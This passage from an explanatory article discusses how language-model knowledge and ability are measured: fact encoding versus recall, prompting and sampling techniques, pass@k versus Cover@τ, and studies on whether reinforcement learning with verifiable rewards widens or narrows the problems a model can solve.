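The prompt has an even larger effect when it restores the context in which a fact probably first appeared in the model's training data. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, drawing eight responses to each question at a temperature of 1. They count a fact as encoded if the model usually completes it correctly after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. They count it as known if the model usually gives correct answers to all four plain questions about it, two of which reverse the direction. For example, one question asks where the band Oasis played its first show, and the reverse asks which band first played at that club.

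The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% without reasoning. With reasoning, they still failed to recall 11% to 12%. The gap between encoding and recall was greatest for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited pages and directly recalled 84.6% of those it encoded. For the least visited pages, it encoded 94.5% of facts and directly recalled only 63.3% of those.

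The definitions exaggerate the gap somewhat. A fact is encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but known only if it passes all four. If a model passed every test 90% of the time, independently, it would encode 99% of facts and know only 66%, even though the tests were equally hard. In reality the tests aren't independent, and the difference between popular and obscure facts is harder to explain this way.

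"Not recalled" is also a weaker claim here than in the work of Gekhman and colleagues. A fact that the model gets right in three of eight draws counts as not recalled, even though another eight draws would almost certainly include the right answer. More draws are enough to find facts like these, but changing the prompt is more practical when the right answer has a probability of one in a million.

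One way to change the prompt is to ask for variety. Li and colleagues found that clearer instructions, and asking for 20 theorems per reply instead of 10, increased both the number of theorems seen and the estimated total. When they instead asked 1,000 times for a single possible use of language models, DeepSeek-V3 gave only 17 different ideas, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 696. These counts measure the variety of replies to that request, so DeepSeek-V3 may be able to produce more than 17 uses.

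Verbalized sampling, a technique from 2025, involves prompting the model for several answers and a probability for each. A program can then pick one according to the stated probabilities. This can bring out answers that rarely appear when the prompt requests only one, but it samples from a different distribution. The model writes the stated probabilities as part of its text, and they need not match the probabilities with which it writes those answers.

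Suppose someone asked a model for four texts like those in the toy example, and it listed Bw at 40%, Aw at 30%, Ax at 20% and Ay at 10%. Picking from this list with those probabilities would give Bw 40% of the time instead of 32%, and would never give Bz. Another request might produce a different list, but even over many requests, the frequencies would depend on how the model writes lists. They don't directly measure how often it would write each text when asked for one.

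Verbalized rejection sampling, also from 2025, addresses models' poor ability to make random choices on request. To get heads 30% of the time, a program flips a fair coin, describes the result and the desired distribution to the model, and asks whether to accept the flip. The model should accept every tail and 3/7 of the heads. If it accepted 60% of the heads instead, heads would make up 0.6/1.6 = 37.5% of the accepted flips. The method is exact only if the model accepts flips at the right rates, which ordinary code could do perfectly. The output shows how well a model can follow a described distribution, not what it would write if asked to flip a coin itself.

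### When a right answer is a lucky guess

The opposite mistake is to treat one right answer among many draws as proof of ability. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts per problem, Qwen2.5-7B got every problem right at least once. Guessing at random among the 30 values gives a 97% chance of finding the right one within 100 attempts.

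They propose reporting the share of problems that a model solves with at least a given probability τ, which they call Cover@τ. If Cover@τ is written G(τ), the chance of at least one success in k attempts, pass@k, is a weighted average of it:

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\, G(\tau)\, d\tau.$$

As k grows, nearly all the weight moves to values of τ close to zero. A model that solves every problem half the time has a pass@1 of 0.5, and so does a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. With ten attempts, the first model's score rises to 0.999 while the second's stays at 0.5. Pass@k makes the first model look better, but a user who gets one answer and can't check it might prefer the second, if it is clear which problems it can solve.

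The original Qwen model had an average accuracy of 8.3% on five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems. It solved 14.9% of the problems at least a fifth of the time, but only 1.1% at least four fifths of the time. For the best trained version, the two shares were 33.6% and 23.3%.

A high reliability threshold can exclude useful abilities. If a program can check answers, as it can for computer code with good tests, a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts is still useful. Such successes are also unlikely to be luck, because hardly any random program passes thorough tests. What counts as ability therefore depends partly on whether anyone can recognise a right answer.

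### Does reinforcement learning widen or narrow the range?

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, rewarding right answers to problems whose answers a program can check. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared such models with the base models they were trained from. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. In one comparison of 32-billion-parameter models, the base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

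They concluded that the training makes existing solutions more likely, adds no new ones, and narrows the range of problems a model can solve. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised pass@k at every k.

To rule out lucky guesses, they read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems. The base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 school mathematics problems that it solved only rarely, and for 5 of 6 such problems from a harder competition. They found the same pattern in programming, where guessing is much harder.

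*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reaches a different result by requiring both the answer and the reasoning to be right. By that standard, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model on two sets of competition problems, even with 1,024 attempts. But an 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, and it may make mistakes on competition mathematics.

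Many of the published comparisons are also too noisy to settle the matter. Yang (2026) points out in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* that neighbouring values of k reuse the same draws, so a curve that stays below zero across many values of k doesn't provide independent evidence at each one. Yang tested nine public models at their usual length limits, including four from the study by Yue and colleagues. Only one showed a statistically supported crossover, and it was no longer supported after correction for the number of comparisons. In several cases there were too few data to detect a crossover of the expected size.

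Length limits can create or hide the effect. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit in 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for the trained version, and the trained model stayed ahead throughout. At 16,000 tokens, the curves crossed, but without clear statistical support. At 32,000 tokens, the crossover was statistically supported.

Yang then ran a cleaner test with the 32,000-token limit, 1,060 new problems and 128 attempts per problem. The table shows each trained model's lead over its base model, in percentage points.

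| Trained model | Parameters | 1 attempt | 128 attempts | Supported crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | +7.6 | −2.0 | yes |
| ProRL | 1.5 billion | +11.4 | −2.1 | yes |
| AceReason | 7 billion | +5.3 | +0.8 | no |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | +3.7 | −0.1 | no |

The losses come from a small group of problems. Each of the two smaller models failed in all 128 attempts on 33 problems that its base model had solved at least once, and solved 11 or 12 that the base model had not. The base model solved two problems in 14 of 128 attempts each, but after ProRL training it solved one of them 105 times and the other never. On the 33 problems, more than half of the trained models' attempts ended in the same wrong answer, which was often the base model's most common mistake.

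Training can therefore widen the range for some problems and narrow it for others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training and found that some became solvable while a growing number of others stopped being solvable. Updating the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed raised pass@256 above the base model's. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that a crossover must occur if the losses extend far enough into the hardest problems the base model can still solve, and need not occur otherwise.

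In these studies, "solvable" always means solvable within a certain number of attempts. In Yang's example, if training lowers the chance of success per attempt from 1% to 0.01%, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts falls from 92% to 2.5%. The model can still produce the solution, but it probably won't in 256 attempts.

Yue et al. and Yang mostly used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, so their results describe a sharpened distribution from which truncation may have removed some correct solutions. But truncation doesn't seem to explain all the losses. Yang drew 4,352 attempts, including 2,048 without top-p truncation, at each of 22 problems that ProRL had lost in an earlier test, and 13 remained unsolved.

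Yang also trained several versions of one 1.5-billion-parameter model and tested them on 3,000 problems with up to 4,096 attempts. All four versions trained by reinforcement learning fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts. At 4,096 they trailed by 10 to 17 problems, though each gap was within its margin of error. A version trained on solutions the model hadn't written itself, as in distillation, stayed ahead of the base model throughout and finished 24 problems ahead, beyond the margin of error.

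Before drawing the 4,096 attempts, Yang had tried to predict the outcome from only 256 attempts per problem. For two of the five versions, the best prediction had the wrong sign. A problem with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 and one with a rate of 1 in 100,000 will both usually show no success in 256 attempts. In 4,096 attempts, the first has a 98% chance of at least one success and the second only 4%.
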